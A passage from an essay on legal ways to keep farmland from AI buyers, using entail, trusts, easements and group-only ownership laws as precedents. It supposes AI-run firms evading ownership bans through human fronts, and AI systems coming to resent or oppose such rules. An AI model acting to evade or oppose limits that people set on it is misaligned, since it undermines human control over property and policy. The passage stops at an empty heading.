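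The rule would work less well for land, because sellers would use it to speculate. Suppose a plot will be worth either $3 million or $500,000 in ten years, with equal chances. Ignoring interest and rent during those years, an ordinary buyer would pay up to $1.75 million. If the seller could cancel the sale after ten years, they would do so if the plot had risen above the sale price. The buyer would keep it only if it had fallen to $500,000, and so would pay no more than $500,000 for it.

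Porat and Sugarman consider versions in which the seller can revoke only if circumstances change, or has to compensate the buyer. Those conditions would raise the price, but a company would still hesitate to put a data centre on land it might lose at any time. A fixed-term lease would also return the land to the family, on a date the company could plan for.

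## Entail: family land that no holder may sell

A landowner who expects later generations to sell the land can try to take away their power to sell it. English families tried this for about six centuries with the entail, a form of ownership that passes land down a family line and stops each holder from selling it outright. For much of that time, heirs and their lawyers looked for ways around it.

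### The statute of 1285

A thirteenth-century father who gave land to his daughter and her husband often specified that it should pass to the couple's children, or return to his family if they had none. In practice, the couple could sell the land once a child was born. The child then inherited nothing, and the father's family lost its claim.

Edward I changed this in 1285 with *The Statute of Westminster the Second (De Donis Conditionalibus) 1285*, usually called De Donis. People who received land on such terms now had "no Power to aliene" (transfer) it. When they died, the land went to their children. If the family line ran out, it returned to the giver or the giver's heirs. The statute applied only to later gifts.

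The holder could still farm the land and collect the rent. But a buyer risked losing it when the holder died, because the next heir could reclaim it with a lawsuit called formedon. If there was no heir, the giver's family could sue instead. A sensible buyer would pay only for the years the holder was likely to live. For the $10,000 plot in the earlier leasing example, 30 years of rent are worth 58 per cent of the full price.

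### How a lawsuit freed the land

That discount gave holders and buyers a shared reason to get rid of the entail. By the fifteenth century lawyers had found a way to do it, called the common recovery. It was a lawsuit in which both sides wanted the same result. In its simplest form it went like this:

1. The buyer sued the holder, falsely claiming to be the land's rightful owner.
2. The holder replied that a third man had guaranteed the title and ought to defend it.
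3. The third man accepted responsibility for the title and then failed to defend it.
4. The court awarded the land to the buyer, free of the entail, and ordered the third man to give the holder other land of equal value.

In theory the heirs could inherit the replacement land instead, but the lawyers always picked a third man who owned no land, so the heirs got nothing. In later centuries the court's crier usually played this part. A holder who wanted full ownership without selling could have a friend act as the buyer and hand the land back afterwards.

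Lawyers traced the method to *Taltarum's Case* of 1472. The judges never formally ruled on it, but lawyers inferred the principle from their discussion of what a recovery would do to land under several entails at once. A recovery also defeated the claims of the giver's family and anyone else in line for the land, as Chest of Books' *Of An Estate Tail Part 4* explains. According to the University of Nottingham, Parliament abolished the procedure in 1833, after which a holder could break an entail with a simple deed.

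Everyone in the courtroom gained from a recovery, and many of the people who lost by it had not been born.

### The strict settlement

From the middle of the seventeenth century, landowners had a better defence, called the strict settlement. A recovery needed the cooperation of whoever held the entail, so lawyers stopped giving the entail to the person in possession. Instead, a landowner's son received only a life interest, which let him use the land and collect its rents until he died. The entail went to the son's own eldest son, who usually had not been born yet.

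Gobbi and Goñi (2019) explain in *Childless Aristocrats* that the arrangement became effective once settlements appointed trustees to defend the unborn heir. Landowners on both sides of the English Civil War had wanted something like it to protect their land from confiscation, since an unborn heir could not have fought for the losing side. Bogart and Richardson (2009), in *Making property productive*, collected estimates that settlements covered between a quarter and three-quarters of English land at their peak.

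Once the grandson turned 21, he and his father could break the entail together, or he could wait for his father to die and break it alone. To prevent this, the father would offer him an immediate income in return for signing a new settlement, which reduced the grandson to a life interest and moved the entail on to his own unborn son. Families usually did this when the heir came of age or married. Two historians quoted by Gobbi and Goñi thought that only "an unusually independent or unusually irresponsible young man" could resist the pressure to sign.

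The $10,000 plot, which would sell for $333,000 today, shows roughly what an heir might ask for in return for signing. Suppose a 21-year-old will inherit it in 25 years, live for another 30, and discount the future at 8 per cent. If he refuses to sign, he can sell the plot for about $698,000 when he inherits it, which is worth $102,000 to him today. If he signs, he gets only 30 years of rent, worth $46,000 to him today. An allowance of about $5,200 a year for the rest of his father's life would make up the difference. The allowance would take about half the rent in the first year and a quarter by the end, so the father can afford it.

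If the father died too soon, nobody could make the heir the offer. The sixth Lord Craven died when his heir was barely 18 and had signed no settlement, so the heir was free to sell large parts of the estate.

A settlement could also last far longer than anyone planned. The second Duke of Northumberland and his son settled the family's estates in 1817. The next two dukes died childless, so the land passed to a cousin and then to the cousin's son. Both had been alive in 1817, which meant the settlement bound them too. The family had to wait 50 years for an heir who could help change it.

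### The rule against perpetuities

English judges refused to let landowners control land much further into the future than this. Under the rule against perpetuities, which grew out of the Duke of Norfolk's Case of 1682, a future gift of land is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail no later than 21 years after the death of the last relevant person who was alive when the gift began.

For example, a woman can leave her farm to her son for life and then to the first of his children to reach 21. Any such child will do so within 21 years of the son's death, apart from a small allowance for pregnancy. She can't leave it to whichever of her descendants is the eldest in 2150, because everyone alive today might die more than 21 years before then.

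The rule forced families to revisit their settlements about once a generation. This was useful because a landowner in 1700 could not have known that a later owner would want to build houses on the fields or dig for coal.

Another objection to entail was that it was unfair. Adam Smith, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), thought that every generation had an equal right to the earth, and found it absurd to restrain the living according to "the fancy of those who died perhaps five hundred years ago". But his premise also raises a problem for free sale, because if no generation has a better claim to the land than the next, it is hard to see why one generation should be able to sell it for ever.

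### What settled land cost its owners

Unless the settlement expressly allowed it, a life tenant could not sell or mortgage the land, grant a lease that outlasted his own life, cut timber or open a mine. In 1829 a barrister told a royal commission about a client who had inherited an estate in 1762, at the age of 11, under a settlement that did not mention timber. Two Lord Chancellors had declined to help, and nobody had cut a tree there for 67 years. Nearly all the old trees had rotted, and no young ones were growing to replace them.

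Life tenants also had less reason to invest. Suppose draining a field costs $10,000 and raises its rent by $1,000 a year forever. At 6 per cent interest, the extra rent is worth $16,700 today, so a full owner would drain the field. A life tenant who expects to live ten more years would receive extra rent worth only $7,400 today, so he wouldn't drain it unless he cared enough about his successor.

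Smith blamed the owners' upbringing as well. He thought a man born to a great fortune would rather decorate the few hundred acres round his house than attend to small savings on the rest. He told doubters to compare the great old estates with the small farms next to them. That comparison can't separate the effects of entail and size, since a very large estate might be badly run even if its owner were free to sell.

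Strict settlements normally set aside payments for widows and younger children, so Smith's complaint that leaving everything to the eldest "beggars all the rest of the children" was too harsh in their case. But the payments burdened land that the family couldn't sell to meet them. By 1747 the Coke family of Norfolk owed relatives a share of the income from 64 of its 83 properties.

The best modern evidence on who gains when land goes to a single heir comes from Germany, where some areas traditionally divided farms equally among the children and others did not. *Long-Term Effects of Equal Sharing* (Bartels, Jäger and Obergruber, 2024) found that the areas that divided farms equally later had higher average incomes and more entrepreneurship. But the study is about inheritance by one child, which a family can practise without an entail.

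Outsiders suffered too, because settlements were private documents. One man bought an estate, built a good house on it and lived there for 40 years. Then the seller's daughter found her parents' marriage settlement, which gave her father no power to sell, and a court awarded her the property.

Families who wanted to escape these restrictions could ask Parliament for a private law, called an estate Act. Bogart and Richardson counted about 3,500 of these between 1660 and 1830. Just over half authorised a sale and another 15 per cent a lease. The Duke of Norfolk got one in 1724, during a building boom, so that he could grant leases of up to 60 years on land in and around London. An Act in 1831 cost one family £534. Before allowing a sale, Parliament typically required the family to put other property into the settlement, so that every beneficiary would receive at least as much support as before.

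The counties whose populations grew most between 1760 and 1830 also had the most Acts for sales and leases, with a correlation of 0.82. Bogart and Richardson take this as a sign that the Acts helped move land into better uses. This is weak evidence, because growing towns would have led landowners to apply for Acts even if the Acts did little for growth. Middlesex, which contained most of London, was also so far ahead of every other county that it may account for much of the correlation. But the figures suggest that families sought permission to sell or lease most often where demand for their land was highest.

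*To destroy the settlement of estate* (2019) examines a random sample of 65 estate Acts from 1660 to 1702 and finds that they were mainly for members of Parliament and their families.

### Selling the land and keeping the money

The *Settled Land Act 1882* eventually gave every life tenant in England the power to sell any part of the estate. They had to give the trustees a month's notice and get the best price they reasonably could. Only the sale of the main house and its grounds required the consent of the trustees or a court. The Act cancelled any clause that forbade or discouraged a sale, and a life tenant's promise not to sell had no legal force.

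The seller could not spend the proceeds. The trustees or the court invested them in government securities, railway bonds, improvements to the estate or other land. The life tenant received the income until death, and the fund then passed to the same heirs, in the same order, as the land would have.

The Act therefore protected the family's wealth but not its hold on the land. It also gave life tenants a good reason to sell. On the $10,000 plot, for example, the interest on the sale price would be twice the first year's rent. Life tenants can spend all of that interest, so the fund never grows, and their successors can afford less and less land, as happened to the earlier family that spent all its interest. The family would lose most of its claim on the land even if the trustees kept the whole sale price safe.

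The *Settled Land Act 1882* applied even to families whose entails Parliament had earlier made unbreakable. It exempted land bought for such a family with money Parliament had provided as a reward for public services.

### The Scottish entail

The Act of 1882 didn't extend to Scotland, where entails had been much harder to break. A Scottish law of 1685 let a landowner name a line of heirs without any limit of time and record it in a public register. If an heir sold the land or borrowed against it, the transaction was void and that heir could lose the estate to the next in line, who therefore had a strong reason to watch for breaches. The entail didn't need each new generation's signature, and an heir couldn't use a common recovery to break it.

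Smith reported that by 1776 more than a fifth of Scotland, and perhaps more than a third, was under strict entail. Gobbi and Goñi cite the historian John Habakkuk's view that English landowners never got entails as strong because English judges firmly favoured free sale.

A perpetual entail could stop an heir from selling, but a legislature could still abolish it, and Parliament dismantled the Scottish system in stages. In 1770 it let holders grant longer leases and recover some of the cost of improvements from their successors. An Act of 1848 let many holders end an entail, some on their own and others with the consent of the relatives next in line. Parliament banned new entails in 1914, and a law passed by the Scottish Parliament ended the remaining ones in 2004.

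### Families that lasted

Entail largely kept land in the family, as its users wanted. Even Smith acknowledged that some great estates in Britain had stayed in one family since feudal times. He also thought entails had been reasonable in lawless periods, when one extravagant lord could endanger thousands who relied on his estate for protection.

Settlements may also have helped families survive by encouraging heirs to have children. Gobbi and Goñi studied about 1,500 heirs to British peerages who married between 1650 and 1882. Those whose families had signed a settlement were about 15 percentage points more likely to have children. Gobbi and Goñi propose that a man who couldn't sell the estate could benefit from its future value only by having someone to leave it to.

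Families that signed settlements might have differed from those that didn't, so Gobbi and Goñi used the heir's birth order to estimate the effect of signing. An heir born after several sisters had an older father, who was less likely to live until the wedding, when families normally signed. As a check, they repeated the analysis for people whom English settlements should not have affected, including women who married Scottish heirs, and found almost no effect.

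Overall, 17 per cent of the married heirs had no children, but with settlements the rate was close to 2.4 per cent, roughly what biology alone would produce. At 17 per cent a generation, about one direct line in six would last ten generations, compared with nearly four in five at 2.4 per cent. The difference for estates was smaller, since a brother or cousin could inherit.

None of this measures how much land the families kept. Rich families with a strong sense of dynasty might have held on to most of it even without entail, but the young Lord Craven's freedom to sell suggests that custom alone did not always keep land in the family.

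### A modern entail against AI buyers

A family that wanted to keep its farm from AI buyers could try something similar, perhaps forbidding sales only to them. Like a legal ban on sales to AI buyers, this would burden heirs much less than a ban on all sales. The hard part would be getting each new heir to keep the restriction when an AI buyer was offering far more than anyone else.

The 21-year-old who wanted $5,200 a year to sign a settlement would want much more if the price of the plot rose. The table keeps the earlier assumptions and adds that the higher price lasts until he inherits.

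| Price of the plot today | Next year's rent | Yearly allowance the heir would want |
|---|---|---|
| $333,000 | $10,000 | $5,200 |
| $667,000 | $10,000 | $14,700 |
| $3.33 million | $10,000 | $91,000 |
| $3.33 million | $100,000 | $52,000 |

If the price doubles while the rent stays the same, then for the first 14 years the allowance is more than the plot earns. If the price rises tenfold and the rent still doesn't change, the father cannot pay the allowance from what the land earns. If the rent rises tenfold too, he can pay it, but only by leasing the plot to someone who will pay that much. The bargain therefore fails soonest when AI buyers bid high because they are patient or expect rents to rise later. It also fails if a family like Huddleston's insists on farming the land itself.

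The father may not want to resist anyway. If he and his heir can break the entail together, they can share $3.33 million now. Under the Scottish system they would have had to wait for a change in the law, but thousands of other families would have had the same reason to ask for one. Those families would include legislators who owned entailed farms, as they included members of Parliament in the seventeenth century. The compromise of 1882, which allowed the land to be sold but kept the money in trust, would be easy to offer because it sounds prudent.

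AI buyers would also have lawyers to help them get around limits on sale. A person could legally buy the farm and then sign a contract giving an AI-run firm control of it. Courts could refuse to recognise such arrangements, but English courts accepted the common recovery for more than 350 years even though they knew the crier had no land to give.

Leases would be a simpler way round the ban. The *Settled Land Act 1882* allowed building leases of up to 99 years, and a lease that long is nearly a sale. A modern entail would also have to cap the length of leases to AI firms, perhaps at 30 years. A 30-year lease might suit a solar farm, but the cap would rule out many of the tenants whose rent could have paid the heir to sign.

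## Trusts and conservation easements

An entail fails once the heirs who could sell the land agree to break it. A landowner who doubts that later generations will refuse AI buyers could instead put the land in a trust. The trustee holds the legal title and decides whether to farm, lease or sell the land, while the beneficiaries, usually family members, receive the income. Trustees can't keep any of the sale price, so a high offer should tempt them less than it would tempt an heir.

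### Why a trustee might sell

Most trusts exist to support their beneficiaries, not to keep a particular asset. Trustees normally have the power to sell, and they must manage the property prudently and treat present and future beneficiaries fairly. A very high offer can make a sale look both prudent and fair.

Suppose a trust owns the plot that earns $10,000 a year in rent, rising by 3 per cent a year, and an AI buyer offers $1 million for it. If the trustee sells, earns 6 per cent a year on the money and pays out 3 per cent, the family gets $30,000 in the first year, and the payments then grow as fast as the rent would have. Every generation receives three times as much, unless rents grow faster than expected. American trustees also generally have to diversify a trust's investments unless they have a good reason not to, and a trust that owns only a farm is not diversified.

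No general rule requires trustees to accept every high offer, but they have less freedom to refuse than Ida Huddleston, who could turn down a fortune because she loved her farm. In the English case *Buttle v Saunders* (1950), trustees had all but agreed to sell a property for £6,142 when a beneficiary offered £6,500. They felt honour bound to the first buyer, but the court held that their duty to get the best price came first. The case shows how little room trustees have for motives other than money, though it doesn't show that a court would force a sale, because these trustees had already decided to sell.

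The founder of a trust can include a purpose clause stating that the trust exists to keep the farm in the family or under human ownership, which gives the trustees a reason to refuse an offer. The founder can also ban sale, which removes the trustees' power to accept. Neither provision is much use if the trustees and the whole family want to sell, because nobody is left to complain. The founder can therefore name an outside enforcer, with no share in the proceeds, who can take the trustees to court.

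### Who can change the terms

Even a ban on sale may not hold if all the beneficiaries want to end the trust. Under an English rule from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to everything in a trust can end it and take the property, whatever the founder wanted. A court can consent for children and unborn descendants if the change would benefit them, and a price several times the land's ordinary value would look like a benefit. Courts in most American states are stricter and won't let beneficiaries end a trust early if that would defeat an important purpose of the founder, so a purpose clause is more useful there.

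Courts can also change a trust's terms when circumstances differ greatly from what the founder expected, a power called deviation. The publisher Joseph Pulitzer left shares in the company that published the *World* newspaper in trust for his family, and his will forbade the trustees to sell them. By 1931 the paper was losing so much money that a New York court allowed a sale anyway, to protect the family's income.

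A high offer for a farm differs from Pulitzer's case because the farm still earns rent if the trustee refuses. But property tax could put the trust in the same position as Pulitzer's. If developers' bids raised the tax above the rent a farmer would pay, a trust that had to lease to farmers would run out of money, and a court might well let it sell the land.

Charitable trusts have a separate rule, cy-près (Norman French for "as near as possible"), which lets a court apply a charity's property to a similar purpose if the original one becomes impossible or impractical. The Buck Trust in California is the best guide to how courts might treat a sudden fortune. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth around $10 million to help people in Marin County, one of the richest counties in the country. The shares' value rose to over $250 million after an oil company bought the firm. The foundation in charge wanted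 to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but a court refused in 1986, holding that a purpose doesn't become impractical just because the money could do more good elsewhere.

By the same reasoning, a charity that holds farmland shouldn't be able to sell it merely because an AI buyer offers enough to protect ten other farms. But a trust has to benefit the public to count as charitable. Protecting wildlife or providing a park would qualify. No court has decided whether preventing AIs from owning land would also qualify.

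### Trusts without an end date

More than twenty American states have repealed or relaxed the rule against perpetuities, so private trusts there can now last for ever or for several centuries. South Dakota did so in 1983, and Florida allows trusts to last up to 1,000 years. The states mostly wanted to attract trust business from rich families, who use these trusts to avoid paying tax each time wealth passes to a new generation.

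Because of that history, several of these states let a trust last for ever but don't let it ban the sale of its property for ever. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to keep land. In South Dakota, a trust can't prevent the sale of property for longer than the lives of people already living plus 30 years, but the limit doesn't apply if the trustee has a power of sale. In Illinois, a perpetual trust must leave the trustee free to sell. Delaware lets trusts hold shares for ever but lets them hold land directly for only 110 years. A family can get round Delaware's limit by putting its farm in a company and the company's shares in trust, but the company's managers can then sell the farm.

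A perpetual trust is much better at preserving a family's money than its land, but it could still help the family keep up with patient AI owners. If it never paid out more than 3 per cent of its fund a year, for example, it would prevent the overspending that makes human wealth shrink in Ramsey's model.

### The National Trust

Charities can protect land from sale more firmly. The strongest example is the National Trust, founded in 1895, which owns about 250,000 hectares in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, or roughly 1.5 per cent of their area. Under the National Trust Act 1907, its council can declare land inalienable by resolution. The Trust can then never sell or mortgage that land, and a later council can't reverse the decision. Most of the Trust's land now has this status.

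The government can still take such land by compulsory purchase, but if the Trust objects, the order has to go through special parliamentary procedure. Opponents can petition Parliament, a committee drawn from both Houses can hear them, and Parliament can block the order. An ordinary farmer facing compulsory purchase has no right to this procedure.

At the end of the 1960s the Trust used the procedure to fight a bypass through the park at Saltram, a country house near Plymouth. It lost, and the road now crosses the park. In the early 1980s the Ministry of Defence wanted to build a bunker on inalienable land at Bradenham, in Buckinghamshire. The Trust granted a lease instead of fighting in Parliament. Angry members forced a special meeting but couldn't stop the lease.

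Protected status seems to have worked better at Hindhead, in Surrey, where a busy trunk road crossed Trust land. The government eventually put the new road in a tunnel, which opened in 2011, and the old one returned to heath. Inalienability wasn't the only reason for the tunnel, because the heath was also an important wildlife site, but a surface road might have had to go through Parliament.

In all these cases a public authority wanted the land for a public project. Private buyers have had little reason to make offers, since the Trust can't sell. They could still ask for a lease, as the Ministry of Defence did. Inalienability doesn't stop the Trust from letting a field to an AI firm.

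An owner that can never sell also needs another way to pay for upkeep. If a house costs £100,000 a year more to maintain than it earns, and investments return 3 per cent after inflation, the Trust would need a fund of £3.3 million to keep it indefinitely. It therefore usually asks for an endowment along with a gift of property, so most farming families cannot afford this kind of protection.

### Selling the right to build

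A conservation easement costs much less, because the family still owns the land. The owner gives or sells a land trust the right to stop certain uses, such as building houses or warehouses. Despite the name, a land trust is usually a non-profit company. The parties record the easement with the county, and it binds every later owner.

Suppose an acre would sell for $15,000 if the buyer could build on it, and for $8,000 if nobody could. If a land trust pays the owner the full $7,000 difference for a conservation easement that bans building, the owner is no worse off, and the next farmer can buy the acre for $8,000.

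Mervin Raudabaugh, the Pennsylvania farmer who refused $15.7 million from data-centre developers, sold his development rights for just under $2 million. That is about $7,700 an acre for his 261 acres, compared with the $60,000 an acre the developers offered. If the restricted land is worth $8,000 an acre, he has about $4.1 million in cash and land, some $11.6 million less than the developers' offer. To match that offer, the land trust would have had to pay about $13.6 million for the easement, nearly seven times what it paid.

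Land trusts can protect land from data-centre developers only where owners will accept far less than the highest offer, or where no developer has arrived yet. With $10 million, a trust could protect about 1,300 acres at the price per acre Raudabaugh accepted, but only about 190 acres if it had to match an offer like the one he refused.

An easement limits what an owner can do with land, but not who can own it. An AI-run firm could buy Raudabaugh's farm from an heir willing to sell. It couldn't build a data centre there, so it would have no reason to pay the price of a data-centre site. But it might still outbid human buyers because it was willing to wait longer for a return, and the easement wouldn't prevent that.

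Some easements in Vermont and Massachusetts do affect who can buy. They give the land trust an option to purchase the farm at its agricultural value if the owner tries to sell to someone who won't farm it. The option mainly stops rich people from buying farms as country estates. A similar clause could let a land trust with enough money buy the land whenever an owner tried to sell to an AI-run firm.

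### Violations and cancelled easements

Land trusts usually inspect each property once a year and can sue an owner who breaks the easement's terms. In a 1999 survey by the Land Trust Alliance, their national association, land trusts reported roughly 500 violations on about 7,400 easements and described most of the violations as minor. Most of those easements were fairly new, so many of the owners had agreed to the restrictions themselves. Later owners may be less cooperative, since nobody paid them to accept the limits.

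No complete national register shows how often land trusts amend or end easements. Better figures come from Australia, where owners sign similar agreements called covenants. Hardy and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Permanence of Conservation Covenants*, found that only 8 of 6,818 covenants with more than one party (0.1 per cent) had ended in release, compared with about 130 of 673 single-party covenants (19 per cent). The two kinds came from different programmes and may have covered different sorts of land, but the gap is so large that having a second party probably matters a good deal. However, few of those owners can have been offered ten times the farm price.

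The second party may also want to give up the easement. In 1993 a Wyoming landowner gave Johnson County an easement over a ranch of about 1,000 acres. Later owners wanted it removed because a company had rights to drill for gas there, and in 2002 the county transferred it to them. A local resident sued. In 2007 the state's Supreme Court ruled that he had no legal right to bring the case but suggested that the attorney general might have one. The attorney general then sued, and the easement was back in force by 2010.

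### The Texas parkland

A dispute in Taylor, a small city near Austin, has followed much the same course. Newsweek's *Texas Family Gave 87 Acres for a Park in 1999* traces the land through five transfers. In 1999 a family sold nearly 88 acres for $10 to the Texas Parks and Recreation Foundation, under a deed saying that the foundation would hold the land "in trust for future use as parkland by Williamson County". (Newsweek names the family as the Blands, while Texas Public Radio (2025) names the Cromwells.)

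In 2003 the foundation passed the land to a county parks foundation, which passed it to the city later that year. Neither deed repeated the words about a park. In 2008 the city transferred the land to its economic development corporation for 39 other acres and $15,000. Ayers (2026) reported in *Rural Charms Drew Residents to Taylor, Texas. Then Came the Data Centers* that the corporation sold the land to the data-centre developer for $10 million. The developer's site covers a little over 50 acres, so it paid about $190,000 an acre.

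The city told Newsweek that nobody involved in the sale knew about the original purpose, and that the staff who had handled many of the earlier decisions had left. After tax breaks for the developer, it expects the project to bring in about $30 million over ten years, and another $20 million for the school district. Taylor Press' *Judge rules in favor of data center* reports that the city and the corporation are refunding half the property tax on each phase for ten years.

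Pamela Griffin, who lives nearby, remembered the former owner telling her father that the land would become a park. She and her relatives found the old deed, and five neighbours sued to stop the project. The city says the wording was a note about the family's intentions, not a restriction. According to Taylor Press, the developer's lawyer argued in court that the company owned the site free and clear because its deed "contains zero records of restrictions".

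The lawyer's argument is weaker than it sounds, because the law normally treats a buyer as knowing what earlier recorded deeds say, even if the latest deed leaves it out. The words "in trust" also suggest more than a hope. But the 1999 deed didn't say who could enforce the promise or what would happen if nobody built the park. In an Ellis County case before the state's Supreme Court, published by Texas Courts, a later seller also left restrictions out of a deed, but those restrictions allowed any adjoining landowner to enforce them.

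In October 2025 Judge Ryan Larson refused to halt construction in Taylor and dismissed the case because the neighbours lacked standing to sue. The development corporation had kept a strip of land 500 to 600 feet wide as a buffer between the houses and the data centre site, so the neighbours' property bordered the strip and not the land they were suing over. The ruling left open whether the 1999 deed still binds anyone.

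The neighbours appealed to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals. In December, the developer asked for three more weeks to file its brief (*Pamela Griffin, Ralph Griffin, Michelle Griffin, Corey Griffin, Individually and as Trustee*, 2025). The case was still pending when the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating the data centre, according to KBEC's *Texas AG investigates Taylor data center over disputed park land*.

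Paxton announced on 17 September 2026 that his office would investigate whether anyone had legally ended the restriction, and would go to court if nobody had. An attorney general can usually enforce a charitable trust when neighbours can't, so this may avoid the problem of standing. But the announcement came 17 months after the sale. In Austin Free Press' *Misdeeds?* (2026), residents said the investigation would matter little unless Paxton quickly got an injunction, because construction would otherwise continue.

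Under a state law described in a 2025 case before the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, a local government must study the alternatives, give notice and hold a hearing before it takes an existing park for another use. The law may not protect land that is only planned as a park.

The family could have written a stronger deed in 1999. One common clause returns the land to the donor's heirs if the new owner uses it for any other purpose. That would have given the heirs a reason to watch the city, but also a reason to hope it broke its promise, since they could then have sold the land to the developer themselves. It would have been safer to give a land trust the right to enforce the deed.

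### Permanence and change

A restriction that can never change may eventually do harm. On the English estate where timber rotted for 67 years, nobody could correct the badly written settlement. An easement that forbids all structures to protect a wheat field might later stop the farmer from building the greenhouses that would keep the farm in business.

But anyone who can correct a restriction can also sell a release from it. Suppose the land trust could release the easement on the earlier acre, which was worth $15,000 before the easement and $8,000 afterwards, for a share of the sale price. When a court ends a donated easement, federal tax rules base the land trust's share on the easement's original share of the land's value, which here is 47 per cent. If a developer paid $60,000, the land trust would get $28,000 and the owner $32,000, four times what the restricted acre was worth. The land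 trust could use its share to buy easements on four similar acres elsewhere.

One such swap might be a good idea, but a land trust that agreed to every swap would keep giving up the land developers most wanted. The money would also protect fewer acres each time, as developers bid up the price of the remaining farms.

Requiring a second body to agree would make releases rarer. If a single guardian had a one in ten chance in each generation of agreeing to lift a restriction, about 35 per cent of restrictions would survive ten generations. If two such guardians had to agree and decided independently, 90 per cent would survive.

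The two consents wouldn't be independent if the same sale enriched both parties. A land trust that is short of money and a county that wants tax revenue might both approve a sale to the same AI buyer in the same year. The second consent would protect the land better if it came from someone who gained nothing from the sale, such as a court or a charity in another state.

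## Collective ownership and land reserved for a group

Trusts and easements protect one property at a time, but some places protect nearly all their land by letting only members of a certain group own it. A law that reserved land for human beings, rather than for a people or a nationality, would ban sales to AI buyers, so the history of these laws is the closest evidence on whether such a ban would hold.

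### The Northern Mariana Islands

The Northern Mariana Islands are a US commonwealth in the western Pacific. *Article XII, Northern Mariana Islands Constitution*, as published by Ballotpedia, allows only people of Northern Marianas descent to acquire "permanent and long-term interests" in land anywhere in the islands. Others may lease land for up to 55 years, including renewals, and may own condominium flats above the first floor.

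Gifts and inheritances count as acquisitions, so an owner can't simply leave a farm to an outsider. A bank can foreclose on a mortgage, but it must give up the land within ten years of the end of the mortgage term. Owners can therefore borrow against their land, which heirs to Native American trust plots mostly could not do. A human-only rule could copy both provisions.

A CNMI Supreme Court opinion describes the restrictions as a 25-year safeguard while the islands joined the United States. The article did not lapse when that period ended in 2011, but voters have been free to repeal it since then.

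Outsiders tried to get round the limits on land ownership by using front owners. *Ferreira v. Borja* describes a partnership formed in 1980. James and Bobbi Grizzard, who could not own land in the islands, would provide $41,000, and Diana Ferreira, who could, would buy a plot in her own name and lease it to the partnership for 40 years, then the legal maximum. If the law ever changed, the partnership would get full ownership at no further cost. Ferreira eventually bought three plots for about $100,000, all paid by the Grizzards. In 1988 Nansay Micronesia, a company, paid the Grizzards $1.1 million for their interests.

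The three sisters who had sold the land argued that the sale was void. The islands' supreme court agreed, reasoning that Ferreira held the land in trust for people who couldn't legally own it. In 1993 a US appeals court rejected this reasoning, finding it incongruous to create a trust in someone's favour and then use that trust to show they had broken the law (Counsel Stack, *Ferreira v. Borja*). When the case returned to the islands' supreme court, one judge wrote that full title now belonged to Ferreira, which would leave the people who had paid with no claim to the land.

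Buying land through a front is risky whichever way courts rule. If they void the sale, sellers have a reason to sue whenever the land rises in value. If they let the front keep the land, the front has a reason to betray whoever supplied the money.

An AI buyer might still find it worthwhile to pay a human front to stay loyal. The earlier plot that rents for $10,000 is worth $333,000 to a person who discounts at 6 per cent and $1 million to an AI firm that discounts at 4 per cent. Suppose the firm gives the front $333,000 to buy the plot, then pays the front and their heirs $20,000 a year for as long as they cooperate. At 6 per cent, those payments are worth $333,000 to the front, as much as they would gain by stealing the plot. At 4 per cent, the payments cost the firm $500,000. The total cost is $833,000, which is less than the $1 million the plot is worth to the firm. Criminal penalties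 for the front would raise the price of loyalty further.

### Fiji

Clans of the indigenous iTaukei people own about 91 per cent of Fiji's land, according to The Fiji Times' *91% of Fiji land iTaukei-owned, 6% is freehold*. The constitution, in the text published by the Asia Pacific Forum, forbids them to part with it permanently except to the state for a public purpose. Land the state no longer needs goes back to the clan.

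Everyone else has to lease. The *iTaukei Land Trust Lease and Licenses Regulations 1984* cap leases at 99 years. The iTaukei Land Trust Board, a public body, grants the leases. For non-farm leases, it asks for the consent of 60 per cent of the clan's adult members, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Chiefs in Fiji often gave away or sold land before British rule, as Dodd (2012) explains in *Reform of Leasing Regimes for Customary Land in Fiji*. The colonial government introduced the ban on sale, partly to prevent the kind of dispossession that Māori had suffered in New Zealand. The ban has been in force since 1880, apart from a gap between 1905 and 1908, and has survived independence and several coups.

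Fiji's system of clan ownership has also contributed to its coups. More than a third of Fiji's people are of Indian descent and can't belong to a landowning clan. Dodd blames conflict over land reform for four coups since 1970. Thousands of leases held by Indian sugar farmers expired in the early 2000s without renewal, and many of Fiji's Indians emigrated. A ban on AI ownership would not exclude any person in this way. But AI systems that did most of the work and could never own the land they worked on might come to resent the rule, or at least oppose it, as Fiji's tenants did.

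The exception for the state became a way around the ban. In 2006 the cabinet approved a land swap for a resort at Momi Bay. A clan would give up 68.7 hectares, which would become freehold, and receive an equal area from the developer. The iTaukei Land Trust Board (2026) reports that the clan's land became freehold but the land it was due in return never became iTaukei land. The clan and its wider community have received over 5.2 million Fijian dollars in rent and other benefits. FBC News' *No other constitution protected iTaukei land* reports former prime minister Frank Bainimarama's claim that the 2013 constitution ended such deals. It also prevents freehold from being converted directly back into iTaukei land, and in July 2026 the Board asked for that clause to be repealed, according to FBC News' *TLTB seeks to repeal Section 29 (5)* (2026).

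Very old leases are also disputed. Two clans own 701 acres at Toko, which a colonial official leased out in 1907 for 999 years. The Australia Today's *999-year land lease under scrutiny in Fiji as iTaukei landowners demand justice* reports that the owners think the lease was for 99 years and that somebody added a digit. The prime minister said one of the nines was in a different ink. The owners say they have never received any money. Raqio's (2025) *TLTB surrenders Toko land’s 999-year lease* reports that the Board has given up the lease, but more than 200 homes already stood on the land.

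### The Philippines

The Philippine constitution reserves land ownership for citizens and for companies that are at least 60 per cent Filipino-owned. Gulf News' *Leasehold or freehold?* adds that foreigners can hold up to 40 per cent of a condominium project. The rule applies throughout the country, but layers of companies can weaken it. Suppose foreigners own 40 per cent of a holding company, which still counts as Filipino. If it owns 60 per cent of a land company and foreigners own the rest, Filipinos have a real stake of only 36 per cent in the land company (60 per cent of 60 per cent). A third layer would reduce that to 22 per cent. Philippine courts can trace ownership through the layers when they suspect that companies are evading the limit this way, and a separate law punishes people who act as fronts.

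Long leases are a legal alternative. In the Philippines, foreign investors could previously lease private land for 50 years and renew once for 25 (Manguiat, 2025, *Republic Act No. 12252*). *Republic Act No. 12252* (Congress of the Philippines, 2025) raised the limit to 99 years and lets investors sell the lease or borrow against it. They must use the land for an approved project, and the lease ends if they withdraw the investment or change the use, so a speculator can't lease land and leave it idle. Both parties to a lease that exceeds the limit risk up to six years in prison.

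### What these rules would do to AI buyers

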